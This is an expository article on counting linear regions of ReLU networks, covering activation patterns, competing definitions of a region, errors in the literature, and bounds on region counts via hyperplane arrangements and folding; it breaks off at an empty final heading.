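# Counting the linear regions of ReLU networks: expressivity, generalisation and VC dimension

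## ReLU networks as piecewise-linear functions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden units each apply the function max(0, z) to the number they receive, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Because each unit is linear on either side of zero, the network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function. It divides the input space into finitely many linear regions, and on each region its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Since 2013 researchers have counted these regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute. Some have also used the count to predict how well a trained network will perform on unseen data.

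ReLU replaced the smooth S-shaped functions that most earlier networks used. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) credits ReLU's popularity partly to experiments by Nair and Hinton in 2010 and by Glorot and colleagues in 2011, in which the simpler function gave competitive results.

### Layers, weights and activation patterns

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, and nothing flows back to an earlier layer. Write x for the input, a list of n0 numbers, and L for the number of layers. In this notation L includes the output layer, so the network has L − 1 hidden layers. Layer l has a matrix of weights Aₗ and a vector of biases bₗ. A hidden layer takes the output hₗ₋₁ of the layer before it and computes

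hₗ = σ(Aₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ), starting from h₀ = x,

where σ applies max(0, z) to each entry separately. Each entry of hₗ is the output of one unit. The output layer applies its matrix and its bias but no ReLU. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. W stands for the number of parameters, U for the number of units, and n for the number of units in each hidden layer when all the hidden layers have the same width. Training changes the parameters and leaves the architecture, the arrangement of layers and units, as it was.

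Without σ, the layers would reduce to a single affine map, because a composition of affine maps is affine. With σ, each hidden unit is on for a given input if the value passed to σ is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of these states for all the hidden units, for example 110110 for a network with six, and an activation region is the set of inputs that share one pattern.

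Now fix a pattern and consider only inputs that produce it. For those inputs, σ in layer l does exactly what multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dₗ would do, with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. With two hidden layers the network becomes

f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = (A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁)x + (A₃D₂A₂D₁b₁ + A₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

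The first bracket is a constant matrix and the second a constant vector, so f(x) = Tx + t for every input in the activation region. The same holds for networks with more layers, except that the products are longer.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units, and all biases zero. A₁ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), A₂ has the rows (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and A₃ is the single row (1, −1, 1). In the pattern 110110, the third unit of each layer is off, so D₁A₁ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying by A₂ gives (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). D₂ leaves these rows unchanged, and A₃ combines them into (−1, 0), so the network's eighteen weights reduce to the linear function −x on this region. The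 pattern also determines the region. The first hidden layer has the required states only if x and y are both positive, and the first unit of the second layer is on only if y exceeds x, so the region is the wedge where y > x > 0.

Under a fixed activation pattern, each unit's input is an affine function of the network's input, so linear inequalities define each activation region. Each region is therefore a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Because the network's function is continuous, the affine maps of neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary.

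In a ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit splits the plane along a straight line and is active on only one side. In an example from Huchette and colleagues, three such lines cut the plane into seven regions. Three units have eight conceivable activation patterns, but no point lies on the inactive side of all three lines, so only seven occur. In a deeper network, a later unit's boundary can bend wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because the affine map that feeds the later unit changes there.

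### A network with one input and three hidden units

Take one input x, three hidden units and one output y, with these weights and biases:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 2)
h₃ = max(0, 3 − x)
y = 1 + 2h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

Each unit switches on or off where the expression inside its bracket crosses zero, so the breakpoints are at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 3. As x increases past each unit's breakpoint, h₁ and h₂ turn on and h₃ turns off. The slope on any piece is the sum of output weight times input weight over the units that are on. When on, h₁ contributes 2 × 1 = 2, h₂ contributes −2 × 2 = −4, and h₃ contributes 1 × (−1) = −1.

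| Inputs | Pattern (h₁h₂h₃) | Slope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 001 | −1 | 4 − x |
| 0 < x < 1 | 101 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 + x |
| 1 < x < 3 | 111 | 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 | 8 − 3x |
| x > 3 | 110 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 5 − 2x |

From left to right, the graph falls gently to 4 at x = 0, rises to 5 at x = 1, falls steeply to −1 at x = 3, and then falls slightly less steeply for all x > 3. The formulas for neighbouring pieces agree at each breakpoint (at x = 1, for example, 4 + x and 8 − 3x both equal 5), so the graph has corners but no jumps.

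Only three of the four slopes are independent, as Münchmeyer (2024) notes for networks of this size in *Shallow Neural Network*, a university lecture built on Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*. The table shows why: all four slopes are sums of the same three numbers, 2, −4 and −1. The slope on the far right equals the slope on the third piece minus the slope on the far left, and this relation holds for any weights that keep the same four patterns. A network can therefore have many pieces without being able to set each one separately, which matters a good deal when the pieces far outnumber the parameters.

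Changing a single weight can also remove a piece. If the output weight on h₂ were 0 instead of −2, the activation pattern would still change at x = 1, but the slope of the graph would not. The network would then have four activation regions but only three affine pieces, and either number could be called the number of linear regions, depending on the definition. Under both definitions, the count depends on the network's weights. The architecture sets only an upper limit, the maximal region count, which is the largest count that any choice of weights gives.

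A ReLU network with one input and a single hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 linear pieces, since each unit adds at most one breakpoint. Adding units allows more and shorter pieces, and with enough of them the network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as closely as desired. This is the one-dimensional case of the universal approximation theorem.

### What a network can express and how it does on new data

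Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce its error on a set of examples with known answers, called the training set. The test set contains further examples that are not used in training. The generalisation gap is the error on the test set (test error) minus the error on the training set (training error). For example, a classifier that mislabels 1% of its training images and 6% of its test images has a gap of five percentage points. A small gap alone does not show that a classifier is good, because one that guesses at random does about equally badly on both sets and has a gap close to zero.

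A piecewise-linear function in one dimension can fit its training data exactly and still predict poorly. Given any m training points with inputs x₁ < x₂ < … < xₘ, a network with m − 1 hidden units, the i-th computing max(0, x − xᵢ), can pass through every point. The output bias equals the first target value, and each output weight, chosen in order, changes the slope so that the line reaches the next point. Training error is therefore zero for any targets, even random coin tosses, in which case the network predicts new tosses no better than chance.

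Expressivity and generalisation are separate questions. Expressivity concerns which functions an architecture can represent or approximate with some choice of weights, and it can be determined mathematically without data. Generalisation concerns how one trained network performs on new examples. It depends on the data and on which of the many functions that fit the training set the training procedure finds. Berzal (2026) notes in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that approximation theorems guarantee neither that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find the right parameters nor that the resulting network will generalise.

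Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish between the functions a network can express and the smaller set it has a realistic chance of learning by gradient descent. A maximal region count concerns only what the architecture can express, so more steps are needed to draw conclusions about test error. The best-known attempt to provide them uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

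### How researchers came to count regions

Researchers began counting linear regions to help explain why deep networks, which have several hidden layers, were doing better in practice than shallow ones, which have only one. The universal approximation theorem doesn't explain the difference, because a single hidden layer can already approximate practically any function if it is large enough. But deep and shallow networks could still differ in how much they can do with a given number of units. In 2011 Delalleau and Bengio had obtained a result of this type for networks that add and multiply, showing that some polynomials need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one. However, practitioners were turning to rectifiers, and the result did not carry over to rectifier networks.

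In 2013, Razvan Pascanu, Guido Montúfar and Yoshua Bengio compared deep and shallow ReLU networks by the number of linear regions they can produce. This measure was convenient because the maximum for a network with one hidden layer could be calculated from a known result. The region boundaries in such a network are hyperplanes (lines when there are two inputs, planes when there are three), and a theorem Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975 gives the largest number of pieces that a set of hyperplanes can cut out. For deep networks, Pascanu and his colleagues constructed weights that produce many regions, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. They then compared k hidden layers of n units with a single layer of the same total, kn units, and found that the deep network could produce far more regions, with an advantage that grows exponentially as layers are added.

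A year later, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, sharpened the bounds and extended the method to other piecewise-linear units. They called the number of regions "a measure of the model's flexibility" and compared two small classifiers, one with a single layer of 20 units and one with two layers of 10. The deeper one used more linear pieces to follow the boundary between the classes more closely. One comparison on one problem is weak evidence, and the paper's theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may never find. Stargalla and colleagues nevertheless credit these two papers with making the number of regions a standard measure of expressive power.

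### Which networks are piecewise linear

The argument with diagonal matrices works for any unit that is affine on finitely many pieces, not only ReLU. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several affine functions, and ReLU is the special case with two functions, one of which is always zero. Networks built from either unit are piecewise linear. This includes convolutional networks, which Huchette and colleagues treat as fully connected networks with restricted weights, and networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next one. Many image classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. But it doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted label still depends only on piecewise-linear scores.

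Most current language models fall outside this class. They are transformers, which alternate attention layers with small feed-forward networks. The original transformer used ReLU there, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts, but BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 moved to GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU's graph is a smooth curve, with no corners to separate linear pieces. SwiGLU is now the usual choice. *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* also reports that it has replaced GELU and similar functions.

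SwiGLU computes two linear functions of the input, passes one of them through the smooth function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the results. Even with a ReLU in place of the smooth function, the product would be quadratic on each piece. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, max(0, z)², in language models. Like ReLU, squared ReLU has activation patterns that divide the input space into regions, but the function on each region is a polynomial of higher degree.

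For a smooth network, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the nonlinear factor of each activation function at its value for one input, which leaves a linear map that matches the layer's output at that input. The frozen values are slightly wrong at neighbouring inputs, so there is no linear region around the point to count. One can also approximate a smooth network by a piecewise-linear one and count the regions of the approximation, but the count depends on how close the approximation has to be.

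Attention would break piecewise linearity even in a transformer with ReLU feed-forward layers. An attention layer averages information from different positions in the text, using weights from a softmax over similarity scores, and these weights vary smoothly with the input. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) recover regions by lowering the softmax's temperature, which controls how sharply the average favours the highest score, towards zero. In the limit, each attention head selects a single position, and the space of inputs to the head splits into polyhedral cells. For a text of N positions, H heads, L layers and internal vectors of dimension d, they prove that the largest possible number of regions grows like N raised to the power min(H, d − 1) × L. Working transformers run at a positive temperature, so this count is for an idealised model, but Su and Liu show that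 the real attention function approaches the idealised one exponentially fast with distance from the cell boundaries.

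## Six definitions of a linear region

Papers on region counting differ on whether a boundary separates two regions when the activation pattern changes across it but the slope does not. Stargalla and colleagues found six commonly used definitions in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network.

| Name | One region is | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs that share one activation pattern | Weights |
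| Full-dimensional activation region | An activation region with positive volume (area, if there are two inputs) | Weights |
| Convex region | One polyhedron in a division of the input space into as few convex polyhedra as possible, meeting face to face, with the function affine on each | Function |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected set, without its boundary, on which the function is affine | Function |
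| Closed connected region | A largest possible connected set with positive volume, including its boundary, on which the function is affine | Function |
| Affine region | All inputs at which the function agrees with one affine map, in one piece or several, if they have positive volume | Function |

The last column matters because different weights can compute the same function. For example, two hidden units can compute the identity function, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its graph is a single straight line, so it has one region under each of the four definitions that depend only on the function. But the first unit is on for positive x and the second for negative x, so there are two full-dimensional activation regions. At x = 0 both units are off, so that point is a third activation region.

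### A network with 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 regions

The small two-input network from Stargalla and colleagues, whose wedge y > x > 0 served as an example above, computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Under the six definitions, in the order of the table, it has 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 regions. Its first hidden layer outputs max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, −y), and these are its activation regions:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
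|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 110110 | y > x > 0 | −x |

Two of the seven are half-lines on the x-axis. They exist because one unit receives y and another receives −y, and both are off only when y is exactly 0. If the bias of one of these units changed slightly, the half-lines would either widen into strips or disappear. The half-lines have no area, so five full-dimensional activation regions remain.

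Three of those five compute −y, so the function doesn't change across the boundaries between them. At the negative y-axis, the unit that receives x switches on, but it feeds only one unit in the second layer, which is off there. Crossing the positive x-axis from below switches off the last unit of the second layer and switches on the middle one. The last unit outputs −y with output weight 1, and the middle unit outputs y with output weight −1, so the contribution is −y on both sides.

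Removing these two boundaries leaves one region for each of the functions 0, −x and −y, so the count is three. The region for −y consists of the lower half-plane and the wedge between the positive x-axis and the line y = x. It spans 225 degrees around the origin, so it is not convex and must be cut in two, which raises the convex count to four. The cut can follow any ray in the lower half-plane strictly between the directions (−1, −1) and (1, 0), such as the negative y-axis, so many different sets of convex regions attain the minimum of four.

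### How a thin slice can join two regions

In this example, the closed connected region for the function 0 contains the quadrant where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, and also the whole positive half of the x-axis, because −y equals 0 there. That half-line runs through the interior of the region for −y, so it belongs to both regions. An open region cannot have a bare line attached to it in this way, because an open set in the plane contains a small disc around each of its points.

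The whisker does not affect the count here, but contact of this kind can join two regions that would otherwise be separate. Stargalla and colleagues give the function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y), which a network can compute with three hidden units in one layer. Three lines through the origin cut the plane into six sectors. The function is zero on two opposite sectors, the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and computes a different affine map on each of the other four. The two zero quadrants touch only at the origin, which connects them if they include their boundaries, so there are six open connected regions and five closed ones.

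Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, constructs a function where the link is a line segment. The function equals −x on two areas of the plane that lie well apart, and y on an area between them. The two formulas agree on the diagonal y = −x, and the part of the diagonal from (1, −1) to (3, −3) connects the two areas where the function equals −x. The function has five open connected regions and four closed ones.

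Affine regions do not have to be connected, so their number is the number of different affine maps that the function equals on sets with positive volume. A function of one input that is zero, rises, falls and is zero again has four connected regions, whether open or closed, but only three affine regions.

### The ordering of the counts and the size of the gaps

For every ReLU network, Stargalla and colleagues show that

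affine ≤ closed connected ≤ open connected ≤ convex ≤ full-dimensional activation ≤ activation,

where each name stands for the number of regions of that kind. Each step follows from the definitions. An affine region contains at least one closed connected region, for example, and full-dimensional activation regions are already convex pieces on which the function is affine, so the smallest such division cannot need more of them. Their examples also show that every one of the inequalities can be strict. Zanotti's *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²*, a second paper from 2025, has a function of two inputs with seven affine regions, eight connected regions and ten convex ones, and adding shifted copies of the function makes the differences as large as one likes.

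The function a network computes does not limit how many activation regions the network can have. If all the output weights are zero, the function is constant and has one linear region, but the hidden layers can still produce many activation patterns. The only general upper limit is 2^U, the number of combinations of active and inactive units in a network with U units.

The four counts that depend on the function are more closely related. In 2020 He and colleagues proved that a function using k different affine maps has at most k! convex regions (k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k). Chen, Garudadri and Rao explain why in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022). The hyperplanes where two of the maps are equal divide the input space into cells. Within each cell, the order of the maps from smallest to largest is fixed, and the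 function is continuous, so it cannot switch from one map to another. Different cells have different orders, and k maps can be ordered in only k! ways, so there are at most k! cells.

Zanotti replaces the factorial bound with a power of k. The graph of each affine map is a hyperplane in a space with one more dimension than the input space. The other k − 1 graphs cut this hyperplane into a number of facets that grows at most like k to the power n0. Apart from its edges, each facet lies either entirely in the graph of the function or entirely outside it. There are k hyperplanes, so the total number of facets grows at most like k to the power n0 + 1. For ten maps and two inputs, the upper bound is 3,628,800 from k!, 1,036 from counting the cells between the 45 lines where two maps agree, and 460 from Zanotti's argument.

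The exponent cannot be much smaller, because Zanotti also constructs functions whose number of open connected regions grows with an exponent that approaches n0 + 1 as k increases. With one input, for example, a zigzag running along k straight lines can have nearly k² pieces because it returns to the same lines repeatedly. A function can therefore have many connected regions but fairly few affine maps.

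### When the definitions agree

Some networks have the same number of linear regions under all six definitions. Stargalla and colleagues construct one and use it to show that exact counting is computationally hard under each definition. The network has a single hidden layer and adds up its units' outputs. The units' boundaries are distinct hyperplanes through the origin, and at least one input turns every unit on.

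Papers often cite Hanin and Rolnick for the more general claim that activation regions and linear regions coincide for almost all weights, but Hanin and Rolnick prove a narrower result. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in parameter space, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being exceptions.

Their linear regions are the open connected pieces that remain after removing every input at which the gradient jumps. Their activation regions exclude inputs at which any unit receives exactly zero, so these regions are full-dimensional. They prove that there are never more linear regions than activation regions, and that each linear region is a union of activation regions, apart from boundaries. They also prove that if two activation patterns each have at least one active unit in every layer, then for almost all weights the network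 has different gradients on the two corresponding regions.

The proof expands the gradient as a sum over the paths from input to output that pass only through active units, where each path contributes the product of its weights. If two patterns differ and both have an active unit in every layer, some path appears in the sum for only one of them. Equal gradients would then require a polynomial in the weights that is not identically zero to equal zero, which happens only on a set of weights with zero volume.

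If an entire layer is off, no path is open and the argument fails. A network with one input, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second shows what can happen:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂ − ½)

The output is zero up to x = ½, rises until x = 1, falls until x = 1½ and is zero after that. The unit h₁ switches on at x = 0, but the output stays at zero because the second layer is off. The network has five activation regions, four connected regions and three affine regions. Small changes to any of its weights and biases shift the breakpoints but don't change the three counts, so the exceptions fill a positive volume of parameter space.

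The boundaries in the two-input example are invisible for a different reason. The activation patterns on either side of them all have an active unit in each layer, and the slopes match only because some weights are exactly zero or cancel exactly. Changing the zero weight from the x unit to the last unit of the second layer to 0.1 would make the output 0.1x − y for x > 0 and y < 0, and the boundary along the negative y-axis would appear.

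Patel and Montúfar (2024) overstate the result in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, writing that neighbouring activation regions have different slopes for all parameters outside a set of measure zero. They cite Hanin and Rolnick and Grigsby and Lindsey, but the one-input network above is a counterexample. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) prove that for almost all networks the activation regions fit together as the cells of a polyhedral complex, which does not establish whether neighbouring cells have different slopes. The error matters little, because Patel and Montúfar's formula for region density counts a unit's boundary only at inputs where an active path leads from that unit to the output.

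*On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) proves the unconditional claim for maxout networks. A maxout unit always outputs one of its affine functions, so with typical weights it never blocks a path. ReLU units can block a path, but they are a measure-zero exception among maxout units.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, explicitly assume that activation regions and linear regions agree. They call this the "Linear Regions Assumption", remark that earlier papers had made it tacitly, and mention the case of a layer that is off. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) later proved a local version in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. It applies at a point where the boundaries of two units in adjacent layers cross. For almost all weights, the four activation regions around that point are separate linear regions if an active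 path connects the input to the output there.

The exception is probably rare in wide networks. If each of 32 units in a layer were off independently with probability one half, the whole layer would be off for about one input in four billion. The exception can be more common in a network with a very narrow layer. It cannot occur in a network with a single hidden layer, because only one pattern has every unit off.

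### Errors from mixing definitions

Researchers have used different definitions from the start. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio counted open connected regions in the paper that began the subject, and Montúfar and colleagues counted closed connected regions in the follow-up, according to the classification by Stargalla and colleagues. Huchette and colleagues define activation regions in the broad sense and then ignore those without volume. Serra and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for full-dimensional activation regions, but their counting program also counts low-dimensional ones. Rolnick and Körding call activation regions "linear regions", as *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) points out.

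Some of this is harmless. The maximal region count is the same with or without low-dimensional activation regions, because one can lower every bias by a tiny amount, with larger reductions in later layers, and thereby give every low-dimensional region some volume without losing any pattern. But several published statements are wrong as they stand:

- Chen and colleagues claimed that two closed connected regions can meet only along their boundaries. Zanotti noticed that a whisker can run through another region's interior. The claim holds for open connected regions.
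- An algorithm that Wang published in 2022 was meant to count closed connected regions. It merges activation regions that touch and share an affine map, but a closed connected region can include a slice that is not made of whole activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues repair it by merging only full-dimensional regions that share a wall, so that it counts open connected regions.
- Zanotti claimed that a smallest possible collection of open connected pieces always consists of pieces that cannot be enlarged. An affine function on the plane is a counterexample: the plane without the origin is one open connected piece, and its closure covers everything, but adding the origin enlarges it.

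Stargalla and colleagues made a closely related mistake in the conference version of their own paper, where they claimed that the smallest collection of open connected pieces is unique. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 found the mistake when they used the model to proofread the extended version, and they adopted its correction.

### Choosing a definition

Stargalla and colleagues don't recommend any one of the six definitions, because the best choice depends on the context. They ask authors to state which one they use and why. Because the definitions are ordered by how many regions they count, an upper bound on activation regions holds under every definition, and so does a lower bound on affine regions.

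Full-dimensional activation regions are the most practical to measure on an actual network, because a program can read the activation pattern directly from the units. Hanin and Rolnick count these regions in their experiments. This count may exceed the number of linear regions, and rewriting the network can change it even if the network's output stays the same.

Comparing the functions that two networks compute therefore requires one of the other four definitions. Open connected regions are the most predictable, since they meet only at their boundaries and one can find them by merging activation regions that share a wall and have the same slope. Convex and affine regions are more common in work on how large a network must be to represent a given function, where the number of distinct affine maps can matter as much as the number of pieces.

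## The largest number of regions an architecture can produce

The maximum number of linear regions for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units equals the largest number of pieces into which n hyperplanes, one for each unit, can cut the input space.

### One hidden layer

With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) counts the regions by adding one line at a time. The plane starts as one region. If there are already m lines and a new line crosses them at m different points, those points divide the new line into m + 1 segments. Each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions. Four such lines therefore give 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 regions, of which three are bounded and eight extend to infinity.

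The count is lower if some lines are parallel or if three meet at a point, because the new line then crosses the others at fewer points. If neither happens, the lines are in general position. In n0 dimensions, general position means any j hyperplanes, with j at most n0, meet in a set of dimension n0 − j, and no n0 + 1 of them share a point.

The argument for lines carries over to higher dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space with one dimension fewer, and the existing hyperplanes cut it into pieces, each of which splits one region. If R(n, d) is the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can form in d dimensions, then

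R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same kind of rule, and the solution for n0 inputs is a sum of binomial coefficients:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n0),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Zaslavsky's theorem covers every arrangement of hyperplanes, and this formula is its special case for general position. For four lines it gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.

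If there are no more units than inputs, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern occurs. With more units than inputs, the sum is soon far smaller than 2ⁿ, because for a fixed number of inputs n₀ it grows only like n to the power n₀. With two inputs, 12 units give at most 79 regions, compared with 4,096 conceivable patterns, and 20 units give at most 211. One-layer networks reach the maximum easily, since an arbitrarily small change to the weights can put any set of hyperplanes into general position.

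### Folding and the sawtooth function

A unit in the first hidden layer can switch on or off only once along a straight line through the input space, but units in later layers can switch more often. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives an example with one input x and two first-layer units, max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x). A second-layer unit computes max(0, 4 max(0, x) + 2 max(0, 1 − x) − 3). It is on for x below −½, off between −½ and ½, and on again above ½.

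Montúfar and colleagues describe the general mechanism as folding. A layer folds its input space when it maps several parts of that space onto the same set of outputs. Later layers receive only those outputs, so any boundary they add appears in every one of the folded parts. For example, a layer that replaces the coordinates of the plane by their absolute values folds the plane along both axes, so all four quadrants land on top of each other. A line that a later layer adds in the folded quadrant appears four times in the original plane, as mirror images.

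The simplest useful fold is the tent function on the interval from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

For x between 0 and ½, only the first unit is on, and T(x) = 2x rises from 0 to 1. For x between ½ and 1, the second unit is also on, and T(x) = 2x − (4x − 2) = 2 − 2x falls back to 0. T therefore stretches each half of the interval [0, 1] over the whole interval, reversing the second half.

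Applying T again gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0 and T(T(x)) traces a second tent, making four linear pieces in total. Each further application turns every piece into a tent, which doubles the number of pieces. After k applications, the graph is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces whose slopes alternate between 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ.

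A network with k hidden layers of two units each computes this function. The subtraction in T needs no extra layer because the next layer's weights can include it. If one layer outputs h₁ and h₂, the next computes max(0, 2h₁ − 2h₂) and max(0, 4h₁ − 4h₂ − 2). Ten such layers have 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21. The same function is the basis of proofs that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size.

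The ten-layer network has only 61 parameters, so it cannot set its 1,024 pieces separately. Moving one breakpoint of the tent in an early layer moves many breakpoints in the final graph. Pascanu and colleagues noted that the regions of a deep network depend on each other in this way, and that a large count is useful mainly for functions with a repetitive structure that the network can exploit.

More units per layer allow more folds. A layer with p units can compute a zigzag of p linear pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, each rising or falling between 0 and 1, and composing L such layers gives pᴸ pieces. The pieces of the zigzag can differ in length. Huchette and colleagues use four units whose zigzag turns at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, and two such layers still give 16 pieces because each piece of the zigzag takes every value from 0 to 1.

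### A lower bound for deep networks

Montúfar and colleagues extend the zigzag to several inputs by folding each coordinate separately. Their network has n0 inputs and L hidden layers, and hidden layer i has nᵢ units, where nᵢ is at least n0. They divide each layer's units into n0 groups of ⌊nᵢ/n0⌋ units (nᵢ/n0 rounded down) and ignore any left over. Each group folds one coordinate into that many segments, so the layer divides the unit cube into ⌊nᵢ/n0⌋ to the power n0 smaller boxes and maps each box onto the whole cube.

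All the hidden layers except the last do this. The last one cuts the cube with hyperplanes in general position, placed so that every region they form reaches into the cube, and folding copies the whole arrangement into every box. The maximal region count is therefore at least

(⌊n₁/n0⌋ × ⌊n₂/n0⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n0⌋)^n0 × (C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n0)).

In a network with two inputs and four units per hidden layer, each hidden layer except the last contributes a factor of 2² = 4 to the lower bound on the maximum number of regions, and the last contributes a factor of 11. Three hidden layers can therefore produce at least 4 × 4 × 11 = 176 regions, while one layer with the same 12 units can produce at most 79. With five hidden layers, the maximum is at least 2,816, compared with 211 for one layer of 20 units.

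A deep network has more connections than a shallow one with the same number of units, so one may prefer to compare networks with equal numbers of parameters. With one output, the three-layer network has 57 parameters and the five-layer network has 97. One-layer networks with 57 and 97 parameters have 14 and 24 units and reach at most 106 and 301 regions, both still below the maximum for the corresponding deep network.

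The earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues lacked the exponent n0 on the first factor. For these networks it gives 44 regions with three hidden layers and 176 with five, fewer than the one-layer maxima of 79 and 211. At this width, it shows an advantage for depth only with six or more hidden layers.

Every region in the construction has positive volume, so a small enough change to the parameters moves the boundaries without removing a region. Montúfar and colleagues conclude that randomly drawn weights have a positive probability of producing at least as many regions, although that probability may be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick show that the average count for random weights is far below the maximum.

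### Upper bounds

The crudest upper bound, 2^U, assumes that the U units can be on or off in any combination. But within a region where all the earlier layers are affine, each unit of the next layer can switch only across a hyperplane, so Zaslavsky's formula gives a limit on the number of pieces into which that layer can cut the region. With two inputs, a layer of four units can produce at most 11 pieces, although the units have 16 on/off combinations. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network.

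*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of induction to prove that a network with n0 inputs and L hidden layers of n units has at most on the order of n^(n0 × L) activation patterns, whatever the weights. Because the bound is on the number of activation patterns, it holds under every definition of a linear region. For a fixed depth and number of inputs, it grows at the same rate in n as the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues.

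| Hidden layers of 4 units, two inputs | One layer, same number of units | Lower bound | Upper bound | 2^U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 44 | 121 | 256 |
| 3 | 79 | 176 | 1,331 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 137 | 704 | 14,641 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 211 | 2,816 | 161,051 | 1,048,576 |

Two further effects lower the upper bound. The first comes from narrow layers. If a layer has one unit, later layers receive only a single number, so within each region all the boundaries they add are parallel. In 2017 Montúfar used this to replace the input dimension in Zaslavsky's formula, at each layer, with the smallest layer width up to that point whenever that width is smaller.

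Inactive units have the same effect as missing ones. If only two units of a layer are on in some region, the layer's outputs for that region lie in a plane at most, however wide the layer is. Later layers cannot restore the lost dimensions. Serra and colleagues combine both limits in the bound

the sum of C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L),

taken over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L from 0 upwards such that no jₗ exceeds n0, nₗ or any of the differences nᵢ − jᵢ for the earlier layers i. One can read jᵢ as the number of inactive units in layer i, which leaves nᵢ − jᵢ dimensions for the layers after it. The proof assumes that the regions have as many active units as the binomial coefficients allow, so that the result is a valid upper limit.

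This refinement doesn't change the bound for the networks in the table, because two inactive units out of four still leave two dimensions, as many as there are inputs. It lowers the bound for a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of four units. That network has 4,096 conceivable patterns, the product of Zaslavsky limits is 15³ = 3,375, and the bound of Serra and colleagues is 1,631.

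### The gap between the bounds

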